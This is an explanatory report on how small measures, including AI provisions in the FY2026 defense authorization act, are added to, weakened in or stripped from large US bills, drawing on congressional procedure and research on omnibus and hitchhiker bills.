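# Which little-noticed clauses survive in broad bills, and how to package AI catastrophic-risk measures

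## What does it mean for a clause to be stripped from a broad bill?

In October 2025 the US Senate passed its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. It included the GAIN AI Act, a clause that would have made the big chip makers put American customers ahead of foreign ones (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The Senate version would also have required the Pentagon to speed up an AI platform for missile warning. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) lists that clause among the few draft AI provisions that were dropped. Neither clause was in the law that President Trump signed in December.

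Congress drops clauses from its largest bills every year, and legislators keep adding and removing them until the last days before the final vote. The 2026 defense act is 1,259 pages long, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Kraus also observes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened inside the annual defense bill. An AI rule can therefore become law or be dropped during negotiations over something else, without ever getting its own debate.

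### From two texts to one law

The House of Representatives and the Senate must pass a bill in identical words before it can go to the president, who signs or vetoes it whole. Each chamber normally writes its own version of a large bill first. The textbook way to reconcile the two versions is a conference committee, a temporary group of House and Senate members that negotiates a single text for both chambers to accept or reject.

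Congress now often skips the conference committee. The Congressional Research Service's short history *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) gives the dates for the 2026 defense bill. The House passed its version on September 10, 2025, by 231 votes to 196, and the Senate passed a different one on October 9, by 77 to 20. The leaders of the two Armed Services Committees then negotiated directly, and on December 8 they published the agreed text as an amendment to an unrelated bill, S. 1071. The House approved it on December 10, the Senate accepted it without changes on December 17, and the president signed it the next day. The defense bills for fiscal years 2022, 2023 and 2025 also went through without a conference committee, though lobbyists and reporters still call the negotiations "conference".

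The negotiators publish an explanatory statement alongside the agreed text. Like a conference committee's joint explanatory statement, it records which House and Senate provisions they kept, changed or dropped. By then an ordinary member can do little about any one provision. A senator who regrets the loss of a single clause can vote against the whole defense bill, but few will.

### Why clauses travel inside bigger bills

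A must-pass bill is one whose failure would do so much harm that legislators expect to enact it. Spending bills are the clear case, because federal offices close when the money runs out. The defense bill is a less obvious case, because it authorizes military spending without appropriating any (Progressive Policy Institute, *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA*, 2025). Congress also doesn't treat the start of the fiscal year as a real deadline for it. Since fiscal year 1977 the bill has become law 45 days late on average, and the 2026 act was 78 days late. It counts as must-pass mostly because Congress has produced one for every fiscal year since 1977, so members plan on the next.

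Most measures have no such momentum. Time for debate and votes in the full chamber is scarce, and in the Senate a minority can hold up an ordinary bill unless sixty of the hundred senators vote to end debate. *Just How Unorthodox?* (Reynolds and Hanson, 2023) draws on interviews with ten people who had helped assemble omnibus spending bills, mostly congressional staff. Aides on the committees that handle public lands described a steady demand for tiny bills, such as one concerning Louisiana homeowners who had no clear title to their houses because of a nineteenth-century surveying error. The committees used to pass such bills with little trouble. After a handful of senators began blocking them, staff started bundling them and looking for a larger bill that was sure to pass. One aide called the NDAA arguably the only must-pass annual authorizing bill left.

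The larger bill that carries a smaller measure is called its vehicle. The smaller measure can be called a rider, though that term is looser. Keith (2008), in *Examples of Legislative Provisions in Annual Appropriations Acts*, avoids it because it is slang and because people disagree about whether it covers only clauses that change the law or also clauses that merely forbid spending money on some purpose. For AI measures, it is useful to define a rider broadly, as a clause attached to a bill whose main subject is something else. The GAIN AI Act, a rule about commercial chip sales in a bill about the armed forces, fits this definition well enough.

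Leaders have their own reason to accept riders, since a popular provision can improve a spending bill's chances, as Keith notes. Critics object that members end up voting on provisions they barely know, and that the package protects clauses that could not pass alone. Defenders answer that many of these clauses have already been thoroughly reviewed, and that the committees responsible for the subject often ask for them.

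### The kinds of broad bill

An omnibus bill joins many measures, often on unrelated subjects, for a single final vote. The most common American form is the omnibus appropriations act, which combines two or more of the twelve regular spending bills that Congress is supposed to pass each year. *Omnibus Appropriations Acts* (Saturno and Tollestrup, 2016) reports that 170 of the 390 regular spending acts for fiscal years 1986 to 2016 became law in omnibus form. Congress still passes such packages. *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ended a partial government shutdown in February 2026. It passed the House by 217 votes to 214 and included several AI provisions.

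Annual authorization bills set policy for an agency and permit spending, but a separate appropriations act must provide the money. The NDAA is the main one Congress still passes each year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act.

Budget reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass bills that change taxes, spending or the debt limit by a simple majority, without the sixty votes usually needed to end debate. But Senate rules keep clauses with no real budgetary effect out of these bills.

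### Stripped, refused and watered down

A clause has been stripped from a bill if it appears in an earlier official version and is missing from a later one. Readers can check this by comparing dated texts, without knowing anyone's motives. For example, the GAIN AI Act was in the Senate text of October 9 but not in the negotiated text of December 8. MeriTalk reported the omission when the agreement came out.

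Which clauses count as stripped depends on which earlier version of the bill is compared with the final law. K&L Gates' *Artificial Intelligence Provisions In The Fiscal Year 2026 House And Senate National* (2025) covers the AI sections of the bill that the Senate committee approved in July. The GAIN AI Act is not among them because it was added later as an amendment, so anyone who compared only the July text with the December law would miss that the clause had existed.

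Section numbers don't reliably show whether a clause survived, either. Section 1533 of the House bill would have required the Pentagon to produce up to twelve generative AI tools, and GovWin IQ reports that this requirement was dropped. The enacted law's section 1533 is also about AI, but it sets up a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, a task that came from section 1623 of the Senate bill. Even careful trackers disagree about which clauses are new. GovWin IQ marks the law's sections on biological data and on AI in cybersecurity training as new, meaning absent from both drafts, but K&L Gates had described House provisions on both subjects months earlier. The wording may have changed enough to justify the label, or the two firms may have worked from different drafts.

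Searching for a clause by its title can also wrongly count it as stripped when the idea passed under another name. The Senate bill included the FIGHT China Act, which would have restricted American investment in Chinese AI and other military-related technologies. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that this measure, like the GAIN AI Act, was in the Senate's version but not the House's. The law has no FIGHT China Act, but it does have a Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which limits the flow of American capital into sensitive technologies in China and other countries of concern.

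Some clauses never appear in an official version of a bill. In late 2025, supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws tried to add the ban to the defense bill. Neither chamber's version contained it, and negotiators declined to add it, so it was never stripped from the bill. A count based on the bill's successive texts would miss clauses refused this way, and news reports may be the only record of them.

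Other clauses stay in but lose some of their force. Section 1535 of the law creates a committee of senior defense officials to plan for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kraus points out that an earlier version defined AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The enacted section leaves the term undefined, so the officials who must plan for AGI also decide what counts as AGI. Reasonable people could call that weakening or sensible flexibility. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied on the bill, treats the section as a success and traces it to section 1626 of the Senate bill and section 235 of the House bill. Neither of those sections survives as a separate text, but it would be odd to call either one stripped.

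A stripped clause can also return, because its sponsors often look for another bill to carry it. K&L Gates lists a Senate section on digital content provenance, the technical standards that let a viewer check where an image or video came from. GovWin IQ's list of AI provisions in the final law has no such section. On December 18, 2025, the day the president signed the defense act, Senators Peters and Ernst introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 3563* (2025), which would have the Pentagon write a roadmap for adopting such standards.

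### Whose attention?

Salience is the amount of attention a matter gets from a particular audience, such as voters, organised interests or legislators. Voters may not know a clause exists while the companies it would bind read every draft. The GAIN AI Act probably meant nothing to most voters, but companies, trade associations and advocacy groups fought loudly over it. The chip maker Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, and Microsoft and Americans for Responsible Innovation backed it. Among legislators, the leaders of a committee may know a clause line by line when most of the members who vote on the final bill have never heard of it.

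The common belief that low public attention dooms a clause looks less certain when we consider each audience separately. If nobody notices a clause, nobody spends money to kill it, and no leader worries that it will lose the package votes. But it may also have no defender, so negotiators who have to shorten a list can easily drop it. It's hard to tell by reasoning alone which effect is stronger, and for which kinds of clause.

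Attention inside Congress seems to help a clause as long as the attention is friendly. In interviews that Reynolds and Hanson collected, a Senate leadership aide described leaders stepping in because an issue has "a ton of buzz" and people raise it with them in every room. But the interviewees also stressed that leaders want assurance that an addition holds nothing controversial enough to lose votes.

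Claims that a defender saved a clause are hard to verify. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped the AI assessment section, section 1533 of the law, survive the final negotiations. That may well be true, but the group has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test whether the section would have survived without its help.

### What the evidence can show

Most research on broad bills starts from the finished law and works backwards. Reynolds and Hanson, for example, took the omnibus spending acts signed between 2007 and 2016, identified the non-spending measures in them, and used plagiarism-detection software to find where the text had come from among the other bills introduced in the same Congress. They traced 235 separate components to 374 bills.

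They could not list the measures that leaders considered for an omnibus and turned down, because no master list exists. The thousands of other bills introduced in the same Congress are not a good substitute, since most were never serious candidates. That pool also leaves out some measures that succeeded, because about 6 percent of the components included in omnibus bills had never been introduced as bills. They therefore made only descriptive comparisons with other enacted laws and did not estimate what makes a candidate succeed.

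Studying only the riders that became law creates a selection problem, because it can make obscurity seem to help a clause survive when it doesn't. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 clauses were in contention, 900 of them obscure, and that 100 became law, 90 of them obscure. Obscure and prominent clauses then passed at the same rate of one in ten (90 of 900 and 10 of 100). But a study of only the 100 that passed would find that 90% were obscure, which could wrongly suggest that obscurity helped.

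Lists of dropped clauses exist but are scattered. Keith's survey names more than a dozen provisions dropped from three omnibus spending acts, and warns against inferring any trend from them.

Comparing official versions of a single bill gives a better denominator for a survival rate, because every clause in the House or Senate text can be checked to see whether it reached the law in some form. By that measure AI clauses did well in 2026, since GovWin IQ found nearly all of the draft AI provisions in the final act. But the comparison leaves out whatever a committee or party leader rejected before any text appeared, and if most clauses that reach an official version survive, that earlier stage may be the harder one to pass. It also shows what the negotiators did but seldom why, so evidence about their motives has to come from interviews, lobbying records and the accounts of people who were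 in the room.

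## How often do small measures become law inside larger bills?

About half of the bills that become federal law in the United States do so inside another bill. The estimate comes from *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020), which compared the texts of bills and laws over two decades. The researchers give the round figure in a short essay on the project, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. They call a bill a hitchhiker if it was introduced on its own but became law as part of another.

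That half is a share of successful bills only. With failed bills included, a sponsor's odds of success range from about 3 in 100 to about 1 in 6, depending on which failures are counted.

### Krutz's count

The first systematic study, Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001), relied on reading. It defined omnibus bills by breadth and length rather than by title, since members can call any bill an omnibus and several real ones lack the word. Krutz began with 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994, most of them chosen for the length of their coverage in the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of what Congress did. To count as omnibus, a bill had to cover either at least three of 19 policy areas, such as health or defense, or at least ten of 224 narrower topics, and its length had to be more than one standard deviation above the average for major bills. Of these bills, 242 met both conditions.

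Congress first used omnibus bills in their modern form in 1950, when it combined the year's spending bills into a single act. Krutz found that omnibus bills multiplied gradually for three decades before reaching new highs in the early 1980s, the period to which many scholars had dated the change. In the later decades they made up 15 to 30 percent of major bills. Their share of the Almanac's coverage of major bills rose from about 15 percent in 1949–1980 to 39 percent in 1981–1994. To check whether a lax definition had produced the trend, Krutz raised the minimum number of policy areas in an omnibus bill from three to five, and the trend looked much the same.

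He then studied which measures leaders attached to omnibus bills, using 3,190 bills from the Almanac that Congress had seriously considered between 1979 and 1994. Leaders had attached 511 of them, or 16 percent. Of the attached bills, 98 percent became law, compared with 28 percent of the others. At those rates, about 500 bills passed as attachments and about 750 by other routes, so about two-fifths of the bills that became law did so inside an omnibus bill.

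The 98 percent is high because nearly all omnibus bills pass, and measures still attached at the end pass with them. It does not measure how often clauses in a draft survive. A measure that negotiators attached in the spring and cut in the autumn could well appear as unattached in the Almanac's year-end account. Also, about a tenth of the 511 were regular appropriations bills, which are not small.

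Krutz fitted a statistical model to all 3,190 bills to explain which ones were attached, an analysis he also published in 2001 in the *American Journal of Political Science*. Identifiable opponents in Congress raised a bill's chance of attachment by up to 30 percentage points, and opposition from the president raised it by up to 39, with the largest effects on bills that otherwise had an even chance. Bills on subjects that many committees share were also more likely to be attached, while prominent bills, measured by lines of Almanac coverage, were less likely to be. He argues that members and presidents accept packaging only as long as they can still decide the biggest questions separately.

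The finding about opposition may partly reflect how the Almanac's reporters told each story. They knew each bill's outcome, and a reporter explaining why a bill needed a vehicle will naturally mention its opponents. Of the 511 attachments, 66 concerned health, 54 defense, and 14 space, science and technology, but without the number of candidates in each field, these counts can't show whether technical measures were less likely to be attached or there were simply fewer of them.

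### How software finds a bill inside a law

Krutz relied on reporters to notice that one bill had gone into another, but software can compare the texts directly. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) developed a method for this using all 28,891 versions of bills from the 2009–10 Congress. They first split each text into sections, because drafters usually give each proposal its own section. That produced 119,704 distinct sections and 7.2 billion possible pairs. They then used a rough filter to discard pairs with little in common, which left 1.6 million for close comparison.

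The close comparison uses an algorithm from genetic sequencing. It looks for ten words that appear in the same order in both sections, then extends the match outward one character at a time. Each matching character raises a score, each mismatch lowers it, and the match ends when too many mismatches accumulate. Two sections can therefore match strongly on one passage even if the rest of their text differs.

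A high score only shows shared wording, and much of the wording that laws share is boilerplate, such as a clause authorizing money or ordering a report. So three readers judged 3,400 of the matches by hand and marked those that contained the same policy idea. The researchers defined a policy idea as a grant of legal authority, meaning a rule on what a government, company or citizen may or must do. They trained a program to screen out boilerplate, then chose a cut-off score of 1,046 because it best separated the remaining real matches from the false ones. The cut-off caught 97 percent of the shared ideas, but only 65 percent of the matches it flagged were real. Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the screen had missed, so the team retrained the screen on more examples before using it.

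Wilkerson and colleagues used the method to match 312 of the 432 substantive sections in the 906-page Affordable Care Act of 2010 to sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which had become law on their own. The act's official history contains almost nothing about where the health provisions came from, because senators substituted them for the entire text of a bill that began as a few pages on mortgage help for military personnel. The Congressional Research Service listed thirteen bills related to the act, but five of them had contributed no policy ideas to it.

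Casas and colleagues used a narrower measure, counting only complete bills that became law inside another bill in the same Congress. Their figure of one half therefore leaves out bills that were only partly included and bills whose text became law in a later Congress.

### A gutted clause can count as a success

Text matching compares wording, but a small change in wording can remove a clause's legal force. Suppose a senator introduces this clause: "Each covered developer shall report any critical safety incident to the Secretary of Commerce not later than 15 days after discovering the incident, and shall provide any related records that the Secretary of Commerce requests." Negotiators put it into a defense bill but change both uses of "shall" to "may". Companies could already report voluntarily, so the clause now requires nothing of them.

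Reynolds and Hanson set their plagiarism-detection software to look for runs of at least six identical words. The invented clause has 35 words. Its opening run, "Each covered developer", has only three words, so it doesn't count. The other two runs have 20 and ten words, so 30 of the 35 words match, or 86 percent.

Their rule required a manual check whenever at least 20 percent of a bill's words appeared in the omnibus, or at least 15 percent if that came to 75 words or more. The weakened clause easily meets that threshold. The manual check might not catch the weakening, because it was meant to confirm that the bill's language appeared in the omnibus, in full or in part, and nearly all of it does. A 1,000-word bill could reach 20 percent with 200 words of definitions, even if the omnibus dropped every duty the bill contained.

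The more elaborate method can also miss a change from "shall" to "may". Wilkerson and colleagues kept only matches containing "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", so their filter accepts both versions. By their own definition, the weakened clause is a different policy idea because it grants different authority, but their score increases with the number of shared characters.

Word matching can also miss a duty that survives in different words. Suppose the final law instead read, "A company that trains a covered model must notify the Commerce Department of every serious safety failure within two weeks." This sentence keeps the main duty almost intact but scores zero because it shares no run of six words with the original.

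In an example from Wilkerson and colleagues' paper, a 2009 Senate bill would have required employers to make "reasonable efforts" to give nursing mothers a private place to express milk. The Affordable Care Act requires employers to provide the place. The software counted the two provisions as one idea, which seems fair, and dropping "reasonable efforts" made the duty stronger. But a negotiator who added the same phrase to a firm duty would weaken it and barely change the similarity score.

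Published hitchhiking rates measure how often a bill's language survives in a larger law. To find out how often a working duty survives, a lawyer would have to read each original bill against the law that absorbed it.

### Half of what?

Members of Congress introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year term, and about 300 pass on their own. If roughly as many again become law inside other bills, then about 3 in 100 bills are enacted that way, and about 6 in 100 are enacted in total.

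The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a research group led by the political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, has extended the count to about 30 years. In *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, Volden, Wiseman and colleagues find that more bills now become law by embedding, their word for hitchhiking, than on their own. They also find large differences between policy areas.

Volden and Wiseman's *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (2024) started instead from bills that had already made some progress. Between 2017 and 2023, about 550 Senate bills per Congress got past the committee stage. The number of these that became law inside other measures rose from 36 in the 2017–18 Congress to 102 in the 2021–22 Congress, while the share that died in the Senate fell from 49 to 37 percent. Among bills that had passed the House and reached the Senate, the share that became law inside other measures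 rose from 7 to 12 percent, and the share that became law alone was 28 percent in every Congress.

In both of those groups, more bills became law on their own than inside other bills. The 30-year study found the opposite overall, but it also counted bills that never got out of their first committee or chamber. Many embedded bills must therefore have made almost no progress before that. Reynolds and Hanson found the same pattern in spending acts, where the added measures had gone through fewer hearings and committee votes than the important laws of the same Congress.

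| Study | Bills in the count | Law inside another bill | Law by other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casas and colleagues | All bills in a typical Congress | about 3% | about 3% |
| Krutz | 3,190 seriously considered bills, 1979–94 | about 16% | about 24% |
| Volden and Wiseman | Senate bills past the committee stage, 2021–22 | 18% | 29% |
| Volden and Wiseman | House-passed bills in the Senate, 2021–22 | 12% | 28% |

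(The first two rows are arithmetic from the published totals and rates. Krutz counted only omnibus vehicles, so some of the 24 percent may have ridden on narrower bills.)

The growth seems to have continued. In a report on the 2023–24 Congress in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series*, Volden and Wiseman say that members kept attaching their language to must-pass bills, such as omnibus spending packages and the annual defense bill.

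Some laws include far more earlier proposals than others. In Wilkerson and colleagues' count for 2009–10, the Affordable Care Act shared 493 policy ideas with bills that members had introduced earlier. The Dodd-Frank financial reform act shared 266, and two defense authorization acts came next. Casas and colleagues found that more Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own. One reason is that the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House, so a senator with a tax measure has to find a House bill to put it in.

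Duplicate bills may inflate these numbers. Members often introduce the same measure in both chambers, and Reynolds and Hanson found an average of 2.4 related bills behind each measure added to a spending act. A study that counts bills without removing duplicates will count one such measure two or three times. A Senate bill can also match a law that began in the House simply because the two bills were introduced as companions. How much of the Senate result this explains depends on how the researchers treated such pairs.

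At the other end of the process, counts that start from introduced bills miss ideas added just before passage. A 2025 study by Jeremy Gelman, listed in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Published and Forthcoming Papers*, traced the ideas in seven landmark laws back to their first appearance in Congress. About 15 percent had entered in the last stage, where nobody could identify a sponsor. Outsiders have the least time to read these late additions.

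### Whose measures get through

Casas, Denny and Wilkerson found that counting hitchhikers, bills that become law inside other bills, doubled the number of members with at least one success. The sponsors of hitchhikers were also much more likely than the sponsors of stand-alone laws to belong to the minority party and to hold no leadership post. In an extreme case, the Affordable Care Act passed without a single Republican vote, yet Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the bills whose language matched it. Its part on nursing home transparency matched a bill by the Republican senator Charles Grassley.

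*Crediting Invisible Work* (Eatough and Preece 2024) measures the productivity of House members in the Congresses from 1989 to 2015. It credits them for sponsoring bills, cosponsoring them, offering amendments, and writing text that passes in someone else's bill, with more credit for rarer kinds of achievement. For example, congressional staff had voted Representative Sheila Jackson Lee the biggest "showhorse" in Congress, and none of the 41 bills she sponsored in the 2007–08 Congress became law. But 64 bills that she had cosponsored from the start did, along with five of her amendments, and two other members' laws contained text from her bills. By this measure, women in the minority party were about 69 percent as productive as men in the majority, compared with 19 percent by the standard Legislative Effectiveness Score, which tracks how far a member's own bills get.

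Still, members who do well at passing standalone bills mostly do well at getting measures into larger ones. Volden and colleagues rebuilt the Legislative Effectiveness Score to include embedded bills and found the same members near the top. For the 2021–22 Congress, Reynolds and Hanson report a correlation between the old and new scores of 0.89 in the House and 0.97 in the Senate. This is compatible with success being more widely spread, because if many junior members each gain one small law, the number of members with a success can double while the ranking hardly changes. For someone trying to place a single clause, the sponsor's general record probably matters more than which party holds the majority.

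### Efficiency or control

Krutz thinks leaders package bills mostly because doing so helps a crowded Congress get its work done. He points to an airport development program that had lapsed in 1980 and needed agreement among five House and four Senate committees. In 1982 Senate leaders attached it to a tax bill that was going to pass. His case is strongest in health policy, where some 22 committees share jurisdiction.

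Critics see packages as a way for leaders to control other members, who must vote on a bill they have barely read. When a reporter asked Senator Robert Byrd whether he knew what was in the omnibus spending package of October 1998, he said only God did. Krutz's own example partly supports the critics. The 1982 attachment solved a coordination problem, but it also closed off debate, and the chairman of the House aviation subcommittee was pleased that it had spared the airport program "contentious amendments".

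Reynolds and Hanson offer a way to test the claim that party leaders control omnibus bills by separating formality from centralization, which the claim conflates. Formality is the degree to which lawmaking happens in public steps such as hearings, committee votes and floor debate. Centralization is the degree to which party leaders, rather than committees or ordinary members, make the decisions. Omnibus bills are plainly informal, but the claim holds only if they are also centralized, and many people can still share in the decisions when the process is private.

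Their interviews suggest that it does. A former Republican leadership aide in the Senate estimated that committee clerks did 90 percent of the work on the spending provisions and that about 2 percent of the issues went up to party leaders. Leaders made the final choice, but they rarely added a measure without approval from the committee responsible for its subject. On some packages, the senior Republican and senior Democrat on that committee in each chamber, known as the "four corners", each named one big item they had to have, then traded smaller ones. Several of the big items were partisan, while the small ones often had support from both parties. Staff wanted time to check the small items, and one aide advised that a sponsor who turns up the day before is too late.

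Reynolds and Hanson found that the majority party sponsored a slightly smaller share of the additions to spending packages than of all laws in four of the five Congresses they studied. If leaders used the packages mainly to reward their own side, that share should be larger. Committee chairs and their minority counterparts also generally accounted for a smaller share of the additions than of all laws. This seems to conflict with Krutz, who expected majority sponsors and party priorities to have an advantage and found evidence that they did. But he compared attached bills with other serious candidates, while Reynolds and Hanson compared them with enacted laws. Both results can be true if majority members have an advantage whether a bill passes alone or in an omnibus, but a smaller one in an omnibus.

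However, Reynolds and Hanson looked only at separable measures in spending acts. They left out riders in the narrow sense, such as a sentence forbidding an agency to spend money on some activity. Leaders probably have the most control over clauses of this kind, since the interviewees named difficult policy riders among the disputes that leaders settle themselves. The decentralized account is therefore well supported for modest measures that the responsible committee has cleared, but it remains plausible that leaders control the fate of clauses that divide the parties.

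A newer theory focuses on voters rather than leaders. *Frankenstein's bills* (Kellogg, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that legislators combine unrelated goals in one bill because the public looks at the title and the central provisions, so the secondary ones can serve interest groups without much notice. Krutz's finding that prominent bills were included in larger bills less often fits this theory, but it fits equally well with his own explanation, that members want a separate vote on large questions.

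## Where can a clause be removed, and who can remove it?

Six groups can remove a clause from a large federal bill before the president signs it: the committee that writes the bill, the leaders of other committees with authority over the subject, the people who control floor amendments, the House–Senate negotiators, the White House, and the party leaders who settle the final text. Most can do so without a recorded vote, and some can do so by not answering a request.

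### The committee's draft

The annual defense bill has the most regular timetable, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) sets out. Work starts around February with the president's budget request, and the Pentagon often sends a list of legal changes it wants. In the House Armed Services Committee, each subcommittee chair drafts one part of the bill, and the full committee chair drafts whatever belongs to no subcommittee. Members then propose and vote on amendments in the spring. The Senate committee works in similar stages but mostly in closed session.

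A chair can leave a clause out of the draft without giving a reason, and a majority of the committee can vote it out later. A sponsor who sits on the committee can respond by offering the clause as an amendment. Anyone else needs a committee member to do that, or a Pentagon office willing to put the clause in its own request. The House committee has often required amendments that raise spending on one item to include a cut elsewhere. This requirement probably favors clauses that order a report or set a standard over clauses that create a program.

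### Consent from other committees

In the House, committees can claim the right to review the parts of another committee's bill that fall within their jurisdiction. A defense bill with a clause on commercial software could therefore go to the commerce committee and wait there. To avoid this delay, the House Armed Services Committee typically requires a member who proposes an amendment in another committee's jurisdiction to bring a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. The same requirement covers clauses in the draft itself.

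A chair can stop the clause by declining to write the letter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on navigating the act, the committee's published report usually prints letters from chairs who agreed to step aside. It doesn't show refusals, so outsiders may never hear about them.

Leaders who assemble spending packages rely on the same kind of consent, which the responsible committee's senior minority members can also refuse. A House committee aide told Reynolds and Hanson that this gives the minority extra leverage, because without agreement from both parties in both chambers "the whole thing just falls out".

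Committee staff have a personal reason to be careful, because a bad provision they cleared will embarrass their chair. For public-lands bills, they check the agency's maps and question its career officials. The sponsor of a technical clause can help them by bringing comparable evidence months in advance, such as comments from the agency that would run the program.

Careful drafting can also reduce the number of committee chairs who must agree. A clause on which AI systems the Pentagon may buy falls within the Armed Services Committees' authority. A reporting duty on every company that trains a large model would do more, but it would also need consent from the committees that oversee commerce.

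### The House and Senate floors

The House Rules Committee, which the majority leadership controls, proposes the terms of debate for each major bill. Its terms for the fiscal 2027 defense bill, drawn up in the summer of 2026, would replace the version Armed Services had recommended with a text printed by the Rules Committee, which the House would treat as already adopted. Leaders can use this step to drop a clause after Armed Services votes and before the bill reaches the floor. The terms also directed the clerk to add the text of a separate bill, S. 1383, to the end of the defense bill after passage.

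Members could offer only the amendments on the Rules Committee's list. One of them, from Representative Chip Roy, would delete section 518, a pilot program that would use voice analysis to choose service members for drug tests. Each side would have five minutes to debate it. The Armed Services chair could also choose listed amendments to combine into packages, with 40 minutes of debate on each package. A small clause is safest in one of these packages because its parts don't get separate votes.

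The Senate usually sets its list of amendments by unanimous consent, so one senator can hold up everyone else's. Senators who wanted votes on their own amendments delayed the fiscal 2026 NDAA this way for about a month, according to Roll Call's *Senate passes NDAA after securing amendments deal* (2025). The eventual deal allowed 17 separate votes and a manager's package of 48 less controversial amendments, which the Senate approved by voice vote. A clause that draws a serious objection is unlikely to make it into such a package.

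In practice, the two party leaders and the two senators who manage the bill can also veto amendments. Legislative Procedure's *The NDAA Amendment Process* found that in 2020 senators had few chances to offer amendments that any of those four opposed. But the managers can help a clause that never gets a floor vote. In 2024, the Senate Armed Services leaders put together a package of 93 amendments and announced that they would use it, along with their committee's bill, as the basis for talks with the House (the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA*).

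Sponsors can also use obstruction. Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees said that a senator who threatens a filibuster sometimes gets a provision attached in return.

### Limits on unrelated clauses

House rules require an amendment to be germane, meaning it must relate to the subject of the bill. The Senate generally requires this only for spending and budget bills and when it has voted to limit debate. This is one reason the Senate can add provisions on unrelated subjects to a House bill.

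Both chambers also have rules against changing general law in an annual spending bill. Keith explains that these rules stop little because they take effect only if a member objects, and the House can waive them in the terms of debate. The House ban also doesn't cover stopgap spending bills, which the House does not count as general appropriations bills. In 1995, senators voted to overrule their presiding officer on the Senate's ban, and the Senate stopped enforcing it for several years.

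The terms for the fiscal 2027 defense bill likewise waived every objection of this kind to the bill's text and the listed amendments. So in the House, these rules threaten an unrelated clause mainly when the leadership wants them to, and an ordinary member who dislikes the clause can't rely on them to remove it.

### House–Senate negotiation and the scope rule

The rules protect a clause most in a formal conference committee. Under the scope rule, the members each chamber sends, called conferees, may settle only the points on which the two versions differ, and only within the range between them. For example, if the House provides $1 billion for some purpose and the Senate $2 billion, the conferees may agree only on a sum from $1 billion to $2 billion (Congressional Research Service, *Resolving Legislative Differences in Congress*, 2019).

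Conferees can generally settle on legal text anywhere between existing law and the proposed change. If only the Senate version contains a reporting duty, they can keep it, weaken it or drop it, but they may not make it stricter than the Senate did. If both chambers have passed the same words, the conferees have no authority to change them, and Senate rules expressly forbid Senate conferees to strike them. Under these rules, the best thing a sponsor can do is get identical wording into both bills.

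In practice the protection is weaker. The second chamber to act usually replaces the first chamber's whole text with its own, which technically puts everything in dispute and lets the conferees write a third version. It's also much harder to say what lies between two reporting duties than between two sums of money. The House can waive the rule in its terms of debate, and the Congressional Research Service's *House Conferees* describes such waivers as frequent. The Senate can waive it with sixty votes. In 1996 the Senate overruled its presiding officer in a decision known as the FedEx precedent, and for several years afterward conferees could add entirely new material there.

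The scope rule covers only conference committees, which Congress now often avoids. A conference must normally meet in public, and its agreement needs signatures from a majority of each chamber's delegation. In the House, the minority party can propose instructions to the conferees before the Speaker names them, and other members can do so later if the talks drag on. In the Senate, opponents can delay the steps needed to set up the conference. Senators shortened that process in 2013, but the faster route isn't available at every stage.

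Committee leaders can avoid all of this by negotiating privately and putting their agreement into an amendment that one chamber sends to the other. The scope rule does not apply to these amendments. The research service notes that even when a chamber rules a conference report out of order, members may be able to propose the same agreement as an amendment between the chambers.

Informal negotiators can therefore add a clause that neither chamber passed and remove one that both passed. Identical wording in the two bills is still a strong argument for keeping a clause, because the chambers have no difference to settle. But the sponsor no longer has a rule to invoke if the negotiators drop it anyway.

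When a bill involves several committees, a formal conference normally includes members from each, sometimes only for the sections in their area. In private talks between the Armed Services leaders, other committees have no guaranteed seat and must rely on being consulted.

### What research on bargaining can tell a sponsor

In 1987 the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast asked why the full House so often defers to its committees when a majority could rewrite any committee's bill. They argued that a committee's power comes from acting last, because its members also serve as conferees and the chamber must accept or reject the conference agreement as a whole. Other members hesitate to amend a bill against the committee's wishes because the committee can undo the amendment in conference.

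They made the argument with a formal model and supported it with evidence that conferees came overwhelmingly from the committees that had handled the bill. The model implies that a clause members add on the floor over the committee's objections should be more likely to disappear in conference than one the committee wrote itself.

Keith Krehbiel replied the same year that committees have less of this power than the model implies. If a majority of a chamber cares enough about an issue, it can avoid a conference by accepting the other chamber's bill or exchanging amendments. If the bill does go to conference, the chamber can instruct its conferees or reject what they bring back.

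Practice supports part of each argument. Instructions to conferees are not binding, which weakens one of Krehbiel's remedies, and committee leaders largely choose the conferees. Congress routinely uses another remedy, exchanging amendments, but committee leaders now write the amendments. An ordinary member still gets a finished text and a single vote. Committees therefore keep the last move even without a conference, at least on the defense bill.

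Other researchers asked which chamber wins. Richard Fenno's 1966 book on the appropriations process compared final spending figures for federal agencies with the sums each chamber had wanted. The Senate's figure prevailed a little over half the time and the House's less than a third, with the rest split between them. In 1977 Gerald Strom and Barry Rundquist explained the Senate's advantage differently, arguing that the chamber that acts second tends to win and that the Senate usually acts second on spending bills. The first chamber has already shaped most of the bill, so it can more easily give way on the second chamber's changes.

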